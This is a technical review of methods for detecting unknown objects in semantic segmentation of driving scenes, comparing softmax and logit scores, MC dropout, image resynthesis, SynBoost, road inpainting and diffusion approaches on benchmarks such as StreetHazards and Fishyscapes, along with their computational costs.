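Hendrycks and colleagues built two test sets without pasted objects. StreetHazards contains simulated streets with 250 foreign objects, rendered with matching light and orientation. BDD-Anomaly contains real driving photographs, with motorcycles, bicycles and trains removed from the training images and treated as anomalies. They compared three scores using a PSPNet segmentation network. On StreetHazards, the maximum logit reached an AP of 10.6%, compared with 6.6% for MSP and 7.5% for MC dropout, which they scored by the variance of the outputs. On BDD-Anomaly, the maximum logit reached 5.4%, compared with 3.7% for MSP and 4.3% for MC dropout. The maximum logit also had the lowest FPR95 on both test sets.

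*Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Galesso, Bravo and colleagues, 2022) compares scores from single, unmodified networks, including the transformer Lawin, on the same two test sets. Each cell again gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Network and test set | MSP | Softmax entropy | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 (ResNet-50), StreetHazards | 9.1 / 22.4 | 11.9 / 22.1 | 13.6 / 23.3 |
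| DeepLabV3 (ResNet-50), BDD-Anomaly | 7.0 / 22.5 | 10.2 / 20.6 | 10.7 / 15.6 |
| Lawin, StreetHazards | 14.8 / 21.5 | 18.2 / 20.8 | 21.1 / 18.8 |
| Lawin, BDD-Anomaly | 7.5 / 20.0 | 10.9 / 17.8 | 8.2 / 24.3 |

The maximum logit has a higher AP than MSP in all four cases, but for the transformer on BDD-Anomaly its AP is clearly lower than that of entropy and its FPR95 is the worst of the three. The advantage of logit scores over entropy therefore does not hold for every network.

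A single network's maximum logit can detect anomalies about as well as the entropy of a deep ensemble. On StreetHazards, the maximum logit reached an AP of 13.6%, while the entropy of an ensemble of the same type of network reached 13.4%. On BDD-Anomaly, the ensemble scored slightly higher, at 11.4% against 10.7%. Galesso and colleagues show one StreetHazards scene in which the ensemble members mostly agree on the wrong class for a large unknown object, so averaging their predictions hardly raises the entropy.

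A score that ranks pixels better does not always detect whole objects better. On validation images from the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, using the maximum logit instead of MSP raised AP from 54.8% to 67.0% but lowered component-level F1 from 14.1% to 10.4%. Many of the extra correct pixels may have belonged to large objects, or the thresholded map may have contained more small false regions.

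### Recent comparisons

Energy also performed similarly to an ensemble in a pixel-level test by Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026). In *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, they used a small subset of MUAD, a driving dataset with labelled unknown objects. Energy had an AUROC of 81.7%, compared with 81.2% for the ensemble's predictive entropy. Combining energy with a score based on the network's features raised the AUROC to 85.4%. They did not report AP or test MSP.

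Feature-based scores can do much better than logit scores. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, a 2026 study of tissue images, measured how often a detector mistook an unknown abnormality for a known one. With a standard threshold, the rate was 48.2% for MSP, 37.0% for the maximum logit and 36.8% for energy, but only 3.3% for a score based on distances between features. The three logit scores rank in the same order as in the AP results from street scenes, although the task is different.

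Some newer segmentation networks, such as Mask2Former, predict a set of masks with class scores for each mask, rather than one set of class logits per pixel. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) multiplies the class scores by the masks to obtain per-pixel values, from which it computes MSP, and *Prior2Former* (2025) applies SML to the per-pixel outputs of Mask2Former. The maximum-logit score can therefore still be computed for these networks, but its inputs are calculated differently, so the results for DeepLab networks may not transfer.

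Researchers still use the logit scores as baselines. *DriveOSS* includes the maximum logit in its benchmark for 3D driving scenes, and *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) names SML and energy as representative uncertainty-based scores. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* also reports that several of the best uncertainty-based methods fine-tune the network on example outliers, typically from COCO.

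## Scores from image reconstruction

Softmax confidence, MC dropout and energy all depend on what the segmentation network computes, so they can miss a sofa whose features match a car's. Reconstruction-based scores instead compare the image with a version regenerated by a model of normal scenes, and are high where the two differ. But the regenerated image also differs from the original in places where nothing is anomalous.

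### Autoencoders

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training on normal scenes makes the rebuilt image as similar to the original as possible. Write x_i for the colour of pixel i and x̂_i for its rebuilt colour. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

s_i = |x_i − x̂_i|

The method assumes that an autoencoder trained on roads and cars will reconstruct a sofa badly. Lis and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to learn general image compression and return a lower-quality copy of any input. The reconstruction error then probably depends more on how detailed an object is than on how unfamiliar it is, so leaves may score higher than a plain cardboard box. Compressing the image more would make the box harder to reconstruct, but it would also lose poles and road markings.

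*Synthesize then Compare* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports an AP of 2.2% for an autoencoder on the simulated street scenes of StreetHazards, a third of MSP's AP. The autoencoder's FPR95 was 91.7%, barely better than the 95% of a random score.

In 2015, Creusot and Munawar narrowed the task to the road by training a small autoencoder, a restricted Boltzmann machine, on patches of road texture. Lis and colleagues reimplemented it with patches of 8×8 pixels and a code of 20 values. In one Lost and Found scene, it detected only the edges of the obstacles, perhaps because the inside of a plain object looks as smooth as asphalt at that scale. Its results improved considerably when the evaluation covered only the road, but it did poorly on the 60 web images, where many road surfaces differ from those in Cityscapes.

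### Image resynthesis

The method of Lis and colleagues uses the predicted label map in place of the autoencoder's code:

1. The segmentation network assigns a known class to every pixel.
2. A generator draws a realistic street scene from the label map alone.
3. A discrepancy network compares the drawn scene with the original image and gives each pixel an anomaly score.

An autoencoder's code can represent a sofa, but Cityscapes has no label for one, so an image generated from a Cityscapes label map shows something else in the sofa's place.

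The generator, pix2pixHD, is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). During training, it produces images from correct label maps, while a second network learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that are harder for the second network to distinguish from real ones.

The label map records that a car is present but not its colour, so a red car may be blue in the generated image. Subtracting one image from the other therefore would not work, and the discrepancy network has to learn which differences matter. It receives the original image, the generated image and the label map. VGG, a network pretrained on image classification, extracts features from both images at several scales, and the discrepancy network measures how well the two sets of features correlate at each position.

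The discrepancy network's training data contains no unknown objects. Lis and colleagues took correct label maps from Cityscapes, changed randomly chosen objects to a different known class, and generated images from the altered maps. If a car was relabeled as a person, the generator drew a person there, and the discrepancy network learned to mark the car's outline. The relabeling imitates a segmentation network mislabeling an unknown object.

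### Why a confident wrong label helps

If the network confidently labels a tiger *person*, softmax entropy will miss the error. Resynthesis generates a person where the tiger stands, and comparing the generated image with the original can reveal the difference. The label's probability does not affect the result, because the generator receives only the most probable label.

The segmentation network's confidence may even help indirectly, because if the whole tiger has one label, the generator gets a clean outline and can draw a recognisable person. An object labelled as road can also stand out, because the generator draws empty road in its place. In a Lost and Found example from Lis and colleagues, the obstacles are missing from both the label map and the generated image, and the discrepancy network finds them. Since the comparison uses VGG features, it may also pick up details that the segmentation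 network has learned to ignore.

Lis and colleagues compared resynthesis with the road autoencoder as well as with dropout and ensemble variance, and resynthesis had the highest AUROC on both test sets. Di Biase and colleagues quote its AUROC as 82% on Lost and Found (93% when the evaluation covered only the road) and 83% on the web images. They also found inconsistent annotations in the web images, where a rock in the middle of the road counts as an anomaly but a similar rock beside the road does not.

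When anomalies are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC but low precision. Di Biase and colleagues rebuilt the resynthesis method with better segmentation and generator networks, which raised its AUROC on Lost and Found to 93%. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, the rebuilt version had an AP of only about 6%. The images and annotations in the two tests are not identical, but they come from the same recordings. The original comparison therefore shows that resynthesis ranks pixels better than the uncertainty scores did, but it does not show that resynthesis gives a usable map of obstacles.

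### Where resynthesis fails

A wrong label reveals an anomaly only if the object generated from it looks different from the real one. Lis and colleagues show examples where the discrepancy network missed both animals that the segmentation network had labelled as people and a load of hay that it had labelled as vegetation. They point out that the label map still shows an obstacle in these cases, so a vehicle would not treat the space as free.

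Fragmented label maps cause a different problem. If the segmentation network splits a dog into several labels, the generator has to draw small patches of each class, and Di Biase and colleagues report that it does this badly. The result differs from the photograph, but so can the result for an ordinary bush if its predicted labels are noisy. The discrepancy network is not trained on such cases. Its training examples use clean, human-made label maps with whole objects swapped, but at test time it receives predicted maps.

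Di Biase and colleagues argue that label swaps also leave out objects merged with the background. This criticism may be slightly too strong. Lis and colleagues draw the new label from the known classes and do not say that they exclude *road*, so some training objects may have merged with the road. Even so, a grey box on grey asphalt leaves only a small difference to detect.

Resynthesis also raises false alarms when a known object looks unusual. Lis and colleagues give the examples of a fence and a dark sky that differ from those in the training data. The segmentation network may label such a fence correctly, but the generator draws a typical fence and the comparison flags the difference. Unfamiliar road surfaces cause the same problem, because the generator draws the kind of road it was trained on.

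### Using softmax confidence to remove false alarms

Xia and colleagues also generate an image from the label map, but they do not train a discrepancy network to detect anomalies. Their method, SynthCP, runs the segmentation network on both images and compares its last-layer features. With f_i(x) for the features at pixel i of the original and f_i(x̂) for those of the generated image, the score is one minus their cosine similarity:

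d_i = 1 − f_i(x)·f_i(x̂) / (‖f_i(x)‖ ‖f_i(x̂)‖)

The score is 0 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction. Poorly drawn cars and buildings also get high scores, so Xia and colleagues added a filter. It replaces d_i with 1 − MSP wherever MSP exceeds 0.999, which gives those pixels scores below 0.001. On StreetHazards, the filter reduced FPR95 from 46.0% to 28.4% and raised AP from 8.1% to 9.3%. The combination also did better than MSP alone, which had an FPR95 of 33.7% and an AP of 6.6%.

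The filter also removes every unknown object that the network labels with more than 99.9% confidence, which is the case resynthesis should handle best. It still improved the overall results on StreetHazards, but Xia and colleagues apparently chose the threshold using the test results, since the table of thresholds contains the same values as the final comparison. The gain also looks smaller next to the maximum logit, which reaches an AP of 10.6% on this dataset without a generated image.

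### SynBoost

Di Biase and colleagues give uncertainty a larger role in their method, SynBoost. Its comparison network, which they call the dissimilarity network, receives the original image, the generated image, the label map and three further maps. Two are softmax entropy and the probability gap. The remaining map is the perceptual difference, which compares VGG features of the original and generated images:

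V = Σ_i (1/M_i) · ‖F_i(x) − F_i(r)‖₁

Here x is a pixel of the original image, r is the corresponding pixel of the generated one, F_i gives the features from layer i of VGG, and M_i is the number of elements in that layer. The perceptual difference responds more to content and structure than to colour. SynBoost scales all three maps to between 0 and 1 and uses them to focus the comparison on uncertain regions.

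Entropy and resynthesis tend to fail on different objects, because entropy works best when an object's predicted labels are fragmented, while resynthesis works best when the object gets a single wrong label. Comparing the resynthesised image with the original can also correct some of entropy's false alarms. For example, entropy is high at an ordinary kerb, but the generator produces a similar kerb, so the two images differ little there.

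SynBoost also changes the training data. Besides the label swaps, Di Biase and colleagues mark void regions in Cityscapes as anomalies and use the label maps that the segmentation network predicts there. These predictions include fragments and merged objects. Uncertainty is usually high in these regions, so the dissimilarity network can learn to use the uncertainty maps. Di Biase and colleagues concede that the method then loses the advantage of needing no examples of unknown objects.

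Finally, SynBoost takes a weighted average of the dissimilarity network's output and the three maps. An ablation study, which removes parts of a method to measure what they contribute, gave the following results on the Fishyscapes validation images. Each cell shows AP, then FPR95, as percentages with the mean and standard deviation over five training runs. The versions appear to be cumulative, so the one without uncertainty maps also lacks the final averaging.

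| Version | Lost and Found | Static |
|---|---|---|
| Full SynBoost | 55 ± 5 / 40 ± 5 | 62 ± 5 / 26 ± 1 |
| Without final averaging | 58 ± 9 / 66 ± 8 | 57 ± 6 / 41 ± 12 |
| Without uncertainty maps | 39 ± 9 / 64 ± 10 | 38 ± 8 / 51 ± 4 |
| Without uncertainty maps or void training | 15 ± 5 / 63 ± 12 | 14 ± 4 / 57 ± 11 |
| Rebuilt image resynthesis | 6 ± 1 / 48 ± 12 | 8 ± 1 / 63 ± 18 |

Feeding the maps into the dissimilarity network raised AP by 19 points on both datasets, a gain that variation between runs would not easily explain. In tests by Tian and colleagues, softmax entropy alone had an AP of only 10% to 14% on the same Lost and Found images, though with other segmentation networks. Uncertainty maps therefore seem to contain useful information that a threshold on entropy cannot extract. The ablation does not show how much of the gain comes from the softmax, because it removes the perceptual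 difference along with entropy and the probability gap.

Training on void regions added even more, 24 points of AP on each dataset. Part of SynBoost's advantage over plain resynthesis therefore comes from examples of unlabelled objects.

The final averaging mainly reduces FPR95, by 26 points on Lost and Found and 15 on Static. Di Biase and colleagues attribute this to the overconfidence of the dissimilarity network, which gives some anomalous pixels very low scores that the uncertainty maps then raise. They chose the weights by trying combinations. When they let the network learn the weights instead, FPR95 on Lost and Found rose from 40% to 59%. Averaging slightly lowers AP on Lost and Found, but the drop is within the variation between runs.

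SynBoost still misses small objects and objects that blend into the background, and it makes errors in scenes unlike city streets. Its performance also depends on the quality of the networks it uses. With a faster but less accurate segmentation network and a different generator, AP fell from 55% to 36% on Lost and Found and from 62% to 33% on Static.

### Road inpainting

Resynthesis replaces the real appearance of the road with a generated one. Inpainting, which fills a missing part of an image from its surroundings, can preserve more of the real appearance. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* describes a method that removes squares of 200×200 pixels from the road and fills each one using the surrounding 400×400 pixels. If an obstacle lies entirely inside the square, the inpainting network usually replaces it with road. If part of the obstacle remains outside, the network may redraw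 the rest.

The squares are placed in steps of 60 pixels and overlap by 70%, which makes it more likely that at least one contains the whole obstacle. About eleven squares cover each point of a wide road, and the method averages their results, giving more weight to squares centred near the point. A discrepancy network then compares the inpainted road with the original. To train it, Lis and co-authors pasted people, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights from Cityscapes onto the road as artificial obstacles.

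They tested the method on 105 daylight images of their own, which later became part of RoadObstacle21, and on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images. The evaluation covered only the road. Each table cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Method | Daylight road images | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting | 84.7 / 2.3 | 87.0 / 3.1 |
| Image resynthesis | 34.5 / 4.1 | 64.4 / 5.1 |
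| Softmax entropy | 26.2 / 10.9 | 29.4 / 41.0 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 13.0 / 49.1 | 48.4 / 33.7 |

Mutual information beats entropy on Lost and Found, where the streets resemble Cityscapes, but falls behind on more varied surfaces. This supports the earlier suggestion that dropout passes disagree on unfamiliar asphalt. The gap between the reconstruction methods also widens on those surfaces, as one would expect if resynthesis draws the wrong kind of road. In 55 images taken during snowfall, inpainting had an AP of 55.3%, against 19.2% for resynthesis and 2.9% for entropy.

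The method can find obstacles only in the area marked as road. On the hidden Lost and Found test images, its FPR95 was 1.0% with the true road area, but 99.1% when a segmentation network supplied the area and left some obstacles outside it. The paper argues that a vehicle would not drive into the omitted areas anyway.

An ablation on the daylight images casts doubt on how much the reconstruction contributes. Replacing the discrepancy network with plain colour differences lowered AP from 84.7% to 15.3%. Replacing the inpainted image with a second copy of the original lowered it only to 81.9%. The trained network clearly accounts for most of the performance, although the paper takes the small drop to 81.9% as confirmation that inpainting matters. Without inpainting, the network is an obstacle detector trained on pasted objects. Replacing the inpainted image with a resynthesised one gave an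 AP of 69.9%, worse than using no reconstruction.

Earlier results support the same conclusion. In the 2019 resynthesis experiments, Lis and colleagues found that a discrepancy network given the label map but not the generated image was less accurate than the full version but still competitive. Xia and colleagues trained networks with and without a generated image as input to find segmentation errors on Cityscapes. Adding the image raised AP from 52.2% to 55.5% for one segmentation network and from 48.8% to 50.0% for another. These results are only indirect evidence about anomalies because they concern errors on known classes.

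JSR-Net reconstructs only the drivable surface and flags regions that do not match the reconstruction. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes such methods as effective but says they require too much computation for easy real-time use. In *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024) credit JSR-Net with strong results on driving benchmarks but note that it does not apply to other kinds of scene.

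### Diffusion models

*Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 paper on road anomalies, lists reconstruction as one of the field's two main approaches. More recent work on reconstruction uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. A model trained only on normal images can start from a partly noised test image. As it removes the noise, it should replace the anomaly with normal content. *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies the main difficulty as removing the anomaly while preserving the structure of everything else. There must be enough noise to remove the sofa, but not so much that the rest of the street changes too.

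Galesso and colleagues add that the many steps make reconstruction slow and that road images are too large for applying diffusion models directly. The pixel-level diffusion methods they surveyed in 2024 all came from medicine or industrial inspection. Instead of reconstructing the image, their own method, DOoD, adds noise to the segmentation network's features and uses a small diffusion model to predict that noise. The diffusion model is trained only on features of known classes, so its prediction should point in the wrong direction for an unknown object. The size of this directional error is the anomaly score.

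DOoD processes each feature vector separately. If the model also received neighbouring features, which are usually similar, it could use them to predict the noise even on an unknown object. An autoencoder that copies any input has much the same problem. Galesso and colleagues report that DOoD matched or exceeded the best methods of the time on common road benchmarks without training on outliers, and that it worked especially well on scenes very unlike the training data.

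Editing the image itself remains possible where speed matters less. Jiang, Ancha and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalies-by-Synthesis*, use a diffusion model to remove anomalies from off-road scenes. They draw the edited image from a distribution proportional to

q(x_edit) · exp(−λ‖x_edit − x_input‖²)

The factor q is high for images that resemble the training data, and the exponential is high for images close to the input. A larger λ therefore keeps more of the original, possibly including the anomaly. At each step, the method estimates the final noise-free image and compares it with the input. This comparison guides the edit without retraining the diffusion model.

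The training images contained vegetation, ground and sky but no buildings, people or vehicles, so the model blended a vehicle into the dirt behind it and buildings into the sky. It also changed pixels slightly throughout the image, so comparing colours alone produced many false alarms. Jiang and colleagues instead compare features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and clean up the result with segments from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model. They evaluated the method on two off-road datasets, RUGD and RELLIS, where a building or a person counts as an anomaly. Success off-road is not enough to tell whether the method would work on a city street, where the model would have to remove a small box while leaving many known objects intact.

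## What each score costs to compute

Softmax confidence and the logit scores add almost no computation to the pass that produces the label map. MC dropout repeats much or all of that pass, and with a large segmentation network it can take longer than regenerating the image.

### Scores from a single pass

A vehicle that uses a label map has to run the segmentation network once in any case. The maximum-logit score then takes 18 comparisons per pixel. Energy takes 19 exponentials, a sum and a logarithm, and MSP follows from the energy and the maximum logit with one more exponential. With E for the energy, softmax entropy is

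H = −E − (p_1 z_1 + p_2 z_2 + … + p_K z_K)

so it needs only some extra multiplications and additions.

For a 2048×1024-pixel image with 19 classes, each of these scores takes at most a few hundred million simple operations. By comparison, a single convolutional layer with 3×3 windows and 256 input and 256 output feature maps takes 77 billion multiplications on a 512×256 grid, and a large network has dozens of layers.

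A score that needs little computation can still be slow if it is poorly implemented. For a later version of Fishyscapes, Blum's team timed segmentation and anomaly detection together on 500 Cityscapes validation images, using a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card. Softmax entropy took over 0.2 seconds longer than MSP, which the team could explain only by inefficient code. The softmax probabilities for one image fill about 159 MB, and reading them once at the card's nominal memory bandwidth of 484 GB per second takes about a third of a millisecond, far less than the extra 0.2 seconds.

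ODIN takes more computation than the other softmax scores. Its input perturbation requires two passes with a backward step between them, roughly three times the computation of one pass. The backward step also requires keeping the first pass's intermediate results in memory. Blum and colleagues could not use the input perturbation with their DeepLabv3+ network because the GPU had too little memory.

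### Repeated passes

MC dropout needs T passes, but they do not all have to start from the image. Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result each time, so a program can compute those layers once, keep their output and repeat only the rest. If the early layers account for a share f of the computation, T passes cost

f + T(1 − f)

times as much as one ordinary pass.

| Share computed once (f) | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes |
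|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 |

Starting dropout near the output saves the most computation, but it keeps most of the features the same in every pass. In the network that Blum and colleagues used, dropout begins in the encoder, so each pass repeats the rest of the encoder and the whole decoder.

A GPU can also process several dropout masks in parallel, like a batch of images. This saves time only if a single image leaves part of the GPU idle, and it multiplies the memory needed for intermediate results. Large street images leave little memory for this. Blum's team cites GPU memory as a limit on parallel processing in their timings.

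Using fewer passes saves time but makes the score noisier. When the probabilities vary only slightly between passes, the mutual information computed from T passes averages 1 − 1/T of its long-run value, or about 80% for five passes. This factor is the same at every pixel, so it does not change their ranking, but the random error does. For two classes whose logit difference varies roughly normally, the relative error of the mutual information is about √(2/(T − 1)), which is 47% for ten passes and 20% for fifty. Ten passes may be enough for a stable average prediction but still give a rather unstable map of mutual information.

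### Memory for the softmax maps

At 4 bytes per number, one softmax map of a Cityscapes image occupies

2048 × 1024 × 19 × 4 bytes ≈ 159 MB

Storing the maps from 20 passes takes 3.2 GB, and storing those from 50 takes 8.0 GB. A GeForce 1080 Ti has 11 GB of memory, which must also hold the network's weights and intermediate results.

Storing them is unnecessary, because predictive entropy and mutual information depend on the passes only through sums. After each pass, the program updates two running totals at every pixel:

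A_c = p_c^1 + p_c^2 + … + p_c^T

B = Σ_t Σ_c p_c^t log p_c^t

It can then discard that pass's softmax map. After the last pass, it computes

H = −Σ_c (A_c/T) log(A_c/T)

MI = H + B/T

The plus sign is correct because B is negative. The totals take 20 numbers per pixel, 19 for A and one for B, or about 168 MB for the whole image. Together with the softmax map of the current pass, the program needs about 327 MB, regardless of the number of passes. Some studies use the variance of the probabilities as the score, which requires a running sum of squares for each class and another 159 MB.

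Running sums remove the memory problem but not the delay, since the passes still have to run. The sums should stay in 32-bit precision even if the network computes in 16-bit, because mutual information is often a small difference between two larger numbers, and rounding error can exceed it.

### Retraining

Blum and colleagues computed MSP and softmax entropy with a publicly available network that others had trained on Cityscapes. The maximum logit and energy can use the same network. MC dropout can do so only if the network was trained with dropout in suitable layers. Otherwise, someone has to add dropout layers and retrain the network, because a network trained without dropout may predict poorly when units are dropped.

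For their dropout network, Blum's team started from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained for 90,000 steps with 16 image crops of 513×513 pixels per step. That makes 1.44 million crops, or about 484 for each of the 2,975 finely annotated training images. The retrained network may also segment known classes less accurately. Keeping the original network for the label map and using the dropout network only for anomalies avoids this loss, but adds a further pass for every image.

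Reconstruction methods such as SynBoost leave the segmentation network unchanged but need an image generator and a comparison network. Tian and colleagues point out that a comparison network needs retraining whenever the segmentation network changes. They compared the training effort of SynBoost with that of two methods that fine-tune on example outliers, PEBAL and Meta-OoD, on an NVIDIA RTX 3090:

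| Method | Trainable parameters | Time per training epoch |
|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 1.3 million | about 12 minutes |
| Meta-OoD | 137.1 million | about 26 minutes |
| SynBoost | 157.3 million | about 33 minutes |

PEBAL trains only the network's last block, for 20 epochs (runs through its training data), which takes about four hours. SynBoost's total is harder to estimate. Di Biase and colleagues trained the comparison network for 50 epochs, which would take about 27 hours at the measured rate, but they used a generator that was already trained, while Tian's figure apparently includes training the generator.

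### SynBoost, module by module

In the Fishyscapes timings, methods that did extra processing after the segmentation pass took up to roughly 100 times as long as single-pass methods. The exception, a score that uses a single layer of the network to measure how common a pixel's features were in training, took about as long as the single-pass methods. A related score, which searches for the most similar training features, needs more than 10,000 searches per layer for each image, and Blum's team considered it infeasible to search several layers.

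Methods in the extra processing category vary widely in how much computation they need. Di Biase and colleagues timed each part of SynBoost, averaging over 100 runs on a GeForce 1080 Ti. The light version uses a faster segmentation network, ICNet, and a different generator. Times are in milliseconds.

| Step | Input resolution | Full version | Light version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 2048×1024 | 1,256 | 47 |
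| Image generation | 1024×512 | 192 | 62 |
| Perceptual difference | 512×256 | 13 | 13 |
| Comparison network | 512×256 | 53 | 53 |
| Total | | 1,514 | 175 |

Segmentation accounts for 83% of the full version's time. Generating the image and comparing it with the original adds 258 ms, about a fifth of the time segmentation takes. In the light version, the same steps add 128 ms to a 47 ms segmentation pass and take up 73% of the total time. Di Biase and colleagues' claim that their method needs "minimal additional computation effort" therefore holds for the slow segmentation network but not for the fast one.

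The comparison network is fast partly because it processes one-sixteenth as many pixels as the segmentation network. If its running time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, it would take about 850 ms at full resolution. An obstacle 16 pixels wide in the original image is four pixels wide at the comparison stage, which may contribute to SynBoost's difficulty with small objects.

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 21 metres in 1,514 ms and 2.4 metres in 175 ms. Segmentation alone accounts for 17 of the 21 metres. If the full version is too slow, switching to a faster segmentation network such as ICNet would save more time than removing the reconstruction, although ICNet is less accurate, with an mIoU of 70.6% on Cityscapes compared with 83.5% for the slower network.

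### MC dropout against reconstruction

The SynBoost timings allow a rough comparison with MC dropout. If each dropout pass reran the whole network and took as long as an ordinary pass, two passes through the segmentation network used in the full version of SynBoost would take 2,512 ms, a second longer than SynBoost itself, and ten would take 12.6 seconds. With ICNet, MC dropout would be slower than the light version of SynBoost if it used four or more passes.

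Sharing the early layers across passes saves time, but not enough for the large network to match SynBoost. Ten passes would finish within SynBoost's 1,514 ms only if the layers after the first dropout layer accounted for no more than about 2.3% of the computation. The limit is about 30% for ICNet, so late dropout could be fast enough with that network.

Xia and colleagues similarly estimate that regenerating the image in SynthCP adds roughly the time of one segmentation pass, while dropout methods typically take more than ten times that long. Reconstruction, usually described as the slow option, is therefore slow only compared with single-pass scores.

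Tian and colleagues timed three methods on an RTX 3090. PEBAL took 0.55 seconds per image on average, Meta-OoD 0.85 and SynBoost 1.95. At test time, PEBAL computes energy from one pass and smooths the map, so its running time is also a reasonable guide to how long plain energy takes on that network.

Running times from different papers are hard to compare. SynBoost took 1.51 seconds on a 1080 Ti in one paper and 1.95 seconds in another on an RTX 3090, a newer and nominally much faster card. Both teams appear to have used similar segmentation networks, but a different resolution, slower code or time spent loading images could explain the gap. Timings from the same computer are more useful, though they still depend on how well the programmers optimised each method.

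Some newer papers call their methods lightweight without reporting a running time. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* proposes a method that needs no retraining and runs it on an RTX 4080. Avoiding retraining reduces preparation but does not show how long the method takes to process an image on the road. The method uses Mask2Former with a large transformer encoder, Swin-L, and then applies CLIP to each suspicious patch of road, so its running time must depend partly on how many patches it finds. The paper says that it adds no model components, although CLIP is a second network that has to run alongside the first.

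Newer graphics cards shorten every pass, but speed alone does not change how many times longer the T passes of Monte Carlo dropout take than the single pass of softmax confidence. More memory and more parallel processors can reduce that ratio if they allow the card to run several dropout masks at once. Faster cards also let developers choose larger segmentation networks, which offset some of the speedup.

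### Dropout-like uncertainty in one pass

Two approaches aim to avoid the repeated passes while keeping the kind of uncertainty that MC dropout measures. Variance propagation calculates the effect of the random masks instead of sampling it. Suppose a layer's output is the weighted sum of inputs h_i with weights w_i, and dropout removes each input with probability r. The output then has

mean = (1 − r) Σ_i w_i h_i

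variance = r(1 − r) Σ_i w_i² h_i²

These formulas are exact for one linear layer. They require a second calculation with squared weights and inputs, which roughly doubles the computation from the first dropout layer onwards. This is still much less computation than ten passes.

Further layers need approximations because a ReLU unit changes the shape of the distribution, and the outputs of one layer vary together because they share the same masked inputs. Ignoring this shared variation simplifies the calculation but can give the wrong answer. If a mask raises the logits for car and building by the same amount, the softmax probabilities of both classes stay the same, but a method that treats the logits as independent would predict that they vary. Storing all variances and covariances of 19 logits takes 190 numbers per pixel. At full resolution, that is 1.6 GB, as much as ten stored softmax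 maps.

Distillation moves the repeated passes to the training stage. A dropout network produces an averaged prediction and an uncertainty map for each training image, and a second network learns to reproduce both in one pass. The second network then runs about as fast as an ordinary segmentation network. But if its training images show only known objects, it learns to reproduce dropout disagreement only in familiar places, such as at kerbs and distant poles. Its output on an unknown object, such as a sofa, is an extrapolation and may not match the dropout network's.

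At best, either approach gives the same answer as MC dropout with many passes, so it also misses objects that every pass labels confidently.

Other single-pass methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from the network's features instead of imitating dropout. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) report that these methods detect unfamiliar inputs well and add negligible computation at test time. They also question whether the methods are well calibrated, meaning whether the estimated uncertainty matches how often the network is wrong. Ranking pixels does not require calibration, so for anomaly detection it matters more that the features are informative, a condition they also mention. This condition fails where a sofa's features match a car's.

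## Results on Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan

MC dropout needs many passes where softmax confidence needs one, so it has to detect unknown objects clearly better to justify the extra computation. Two benchmark studies compared the methods on street scenes, with conflicting results. MC dropout has a much higher AP than softmax confidence on Fishyscapes, about the same on RoadAnomaly21 and a much lower one on RoadObstacle21. Both studies date from 2019 to 2021 and tested convolutional networks of that time. They also took many of their scores from different networks, which makes the conflict harder to interpret.

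### Fishyscapes

The first Fishyscapes results appeared in 2019, and Blum and colleagues published a journal version of the study in September 2021. Each cell of the table gives AP, then FPR95, in percent, on the test images, and the column headings give the AP of a random score. The figures up to June 2019 for the first four scores come from Blum and colleagues. Di Biase and colleagues supply the rest, and their figures for entropy and MC dropout on Lost and Found and Static match the originals. For image resynthesis, they used their own rebuilt version. The void classifier is a network trained with the Cityscapes void pixels as an extra class.

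| Score | Lost and Found (chance 0.3) | Static (chance 2.5) | Web, June 2019 (chance 2.8) | Web, October 2020 | mIoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1.8 / 44.8 | 12.9 / 39.8 | 17.8 / 38.1 | – | 80.3 |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 / 44.8 | 15.4 / 39.8 | 23.8 / 37.8 | 16.6 / 39.8 | 80.3 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 9.8 / 38.5 | 48.7 / 15.5 | 54.7 / 15.3 | 35.8 / 25.7 | 73.8 |
| Void classifier | 10.3 / 22.1 | 45.0 / 19.4 | 56.8 / 14.7 | – | 70.4 |
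| Image resynthesis | 5.7 / 48.1 | 29.6 / 27.1 | – | 12.5 / 51.3 | 83.5 |
| SynBoost | 43.2 / 15.8 | 72.6 / 18.8 | – | 61.3 / 18.9 | 83.5 |

MC dropout has about three times the AP of softmax entropy on both Static and Lost and Found. It also cuts FPR95 by more than half on Static, but by only six percentage points on the real photographs of Lost and Found, where its AP is still low at 9.8%. MC dropout roughly matches the void classifier in AP without needing void pixels as training examples.

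The large gain on Static could come from how the objects were pasted in. Di Biase and colleagues suggest that uncertainty methods do well there because pasted objects are easier to detect. The Web results are evidence against this for MC dropout. Between March and June 2019, Blum's team made the pasted objects blend in better. One method, which measures how common a pixel's features were in training, then fell from 78.9% to 41.9% AP, while MC dropout rose slightly, from 52.1% to 54.7%. If MC dropout had relied on the same editing traces, its AP should have fallen too.

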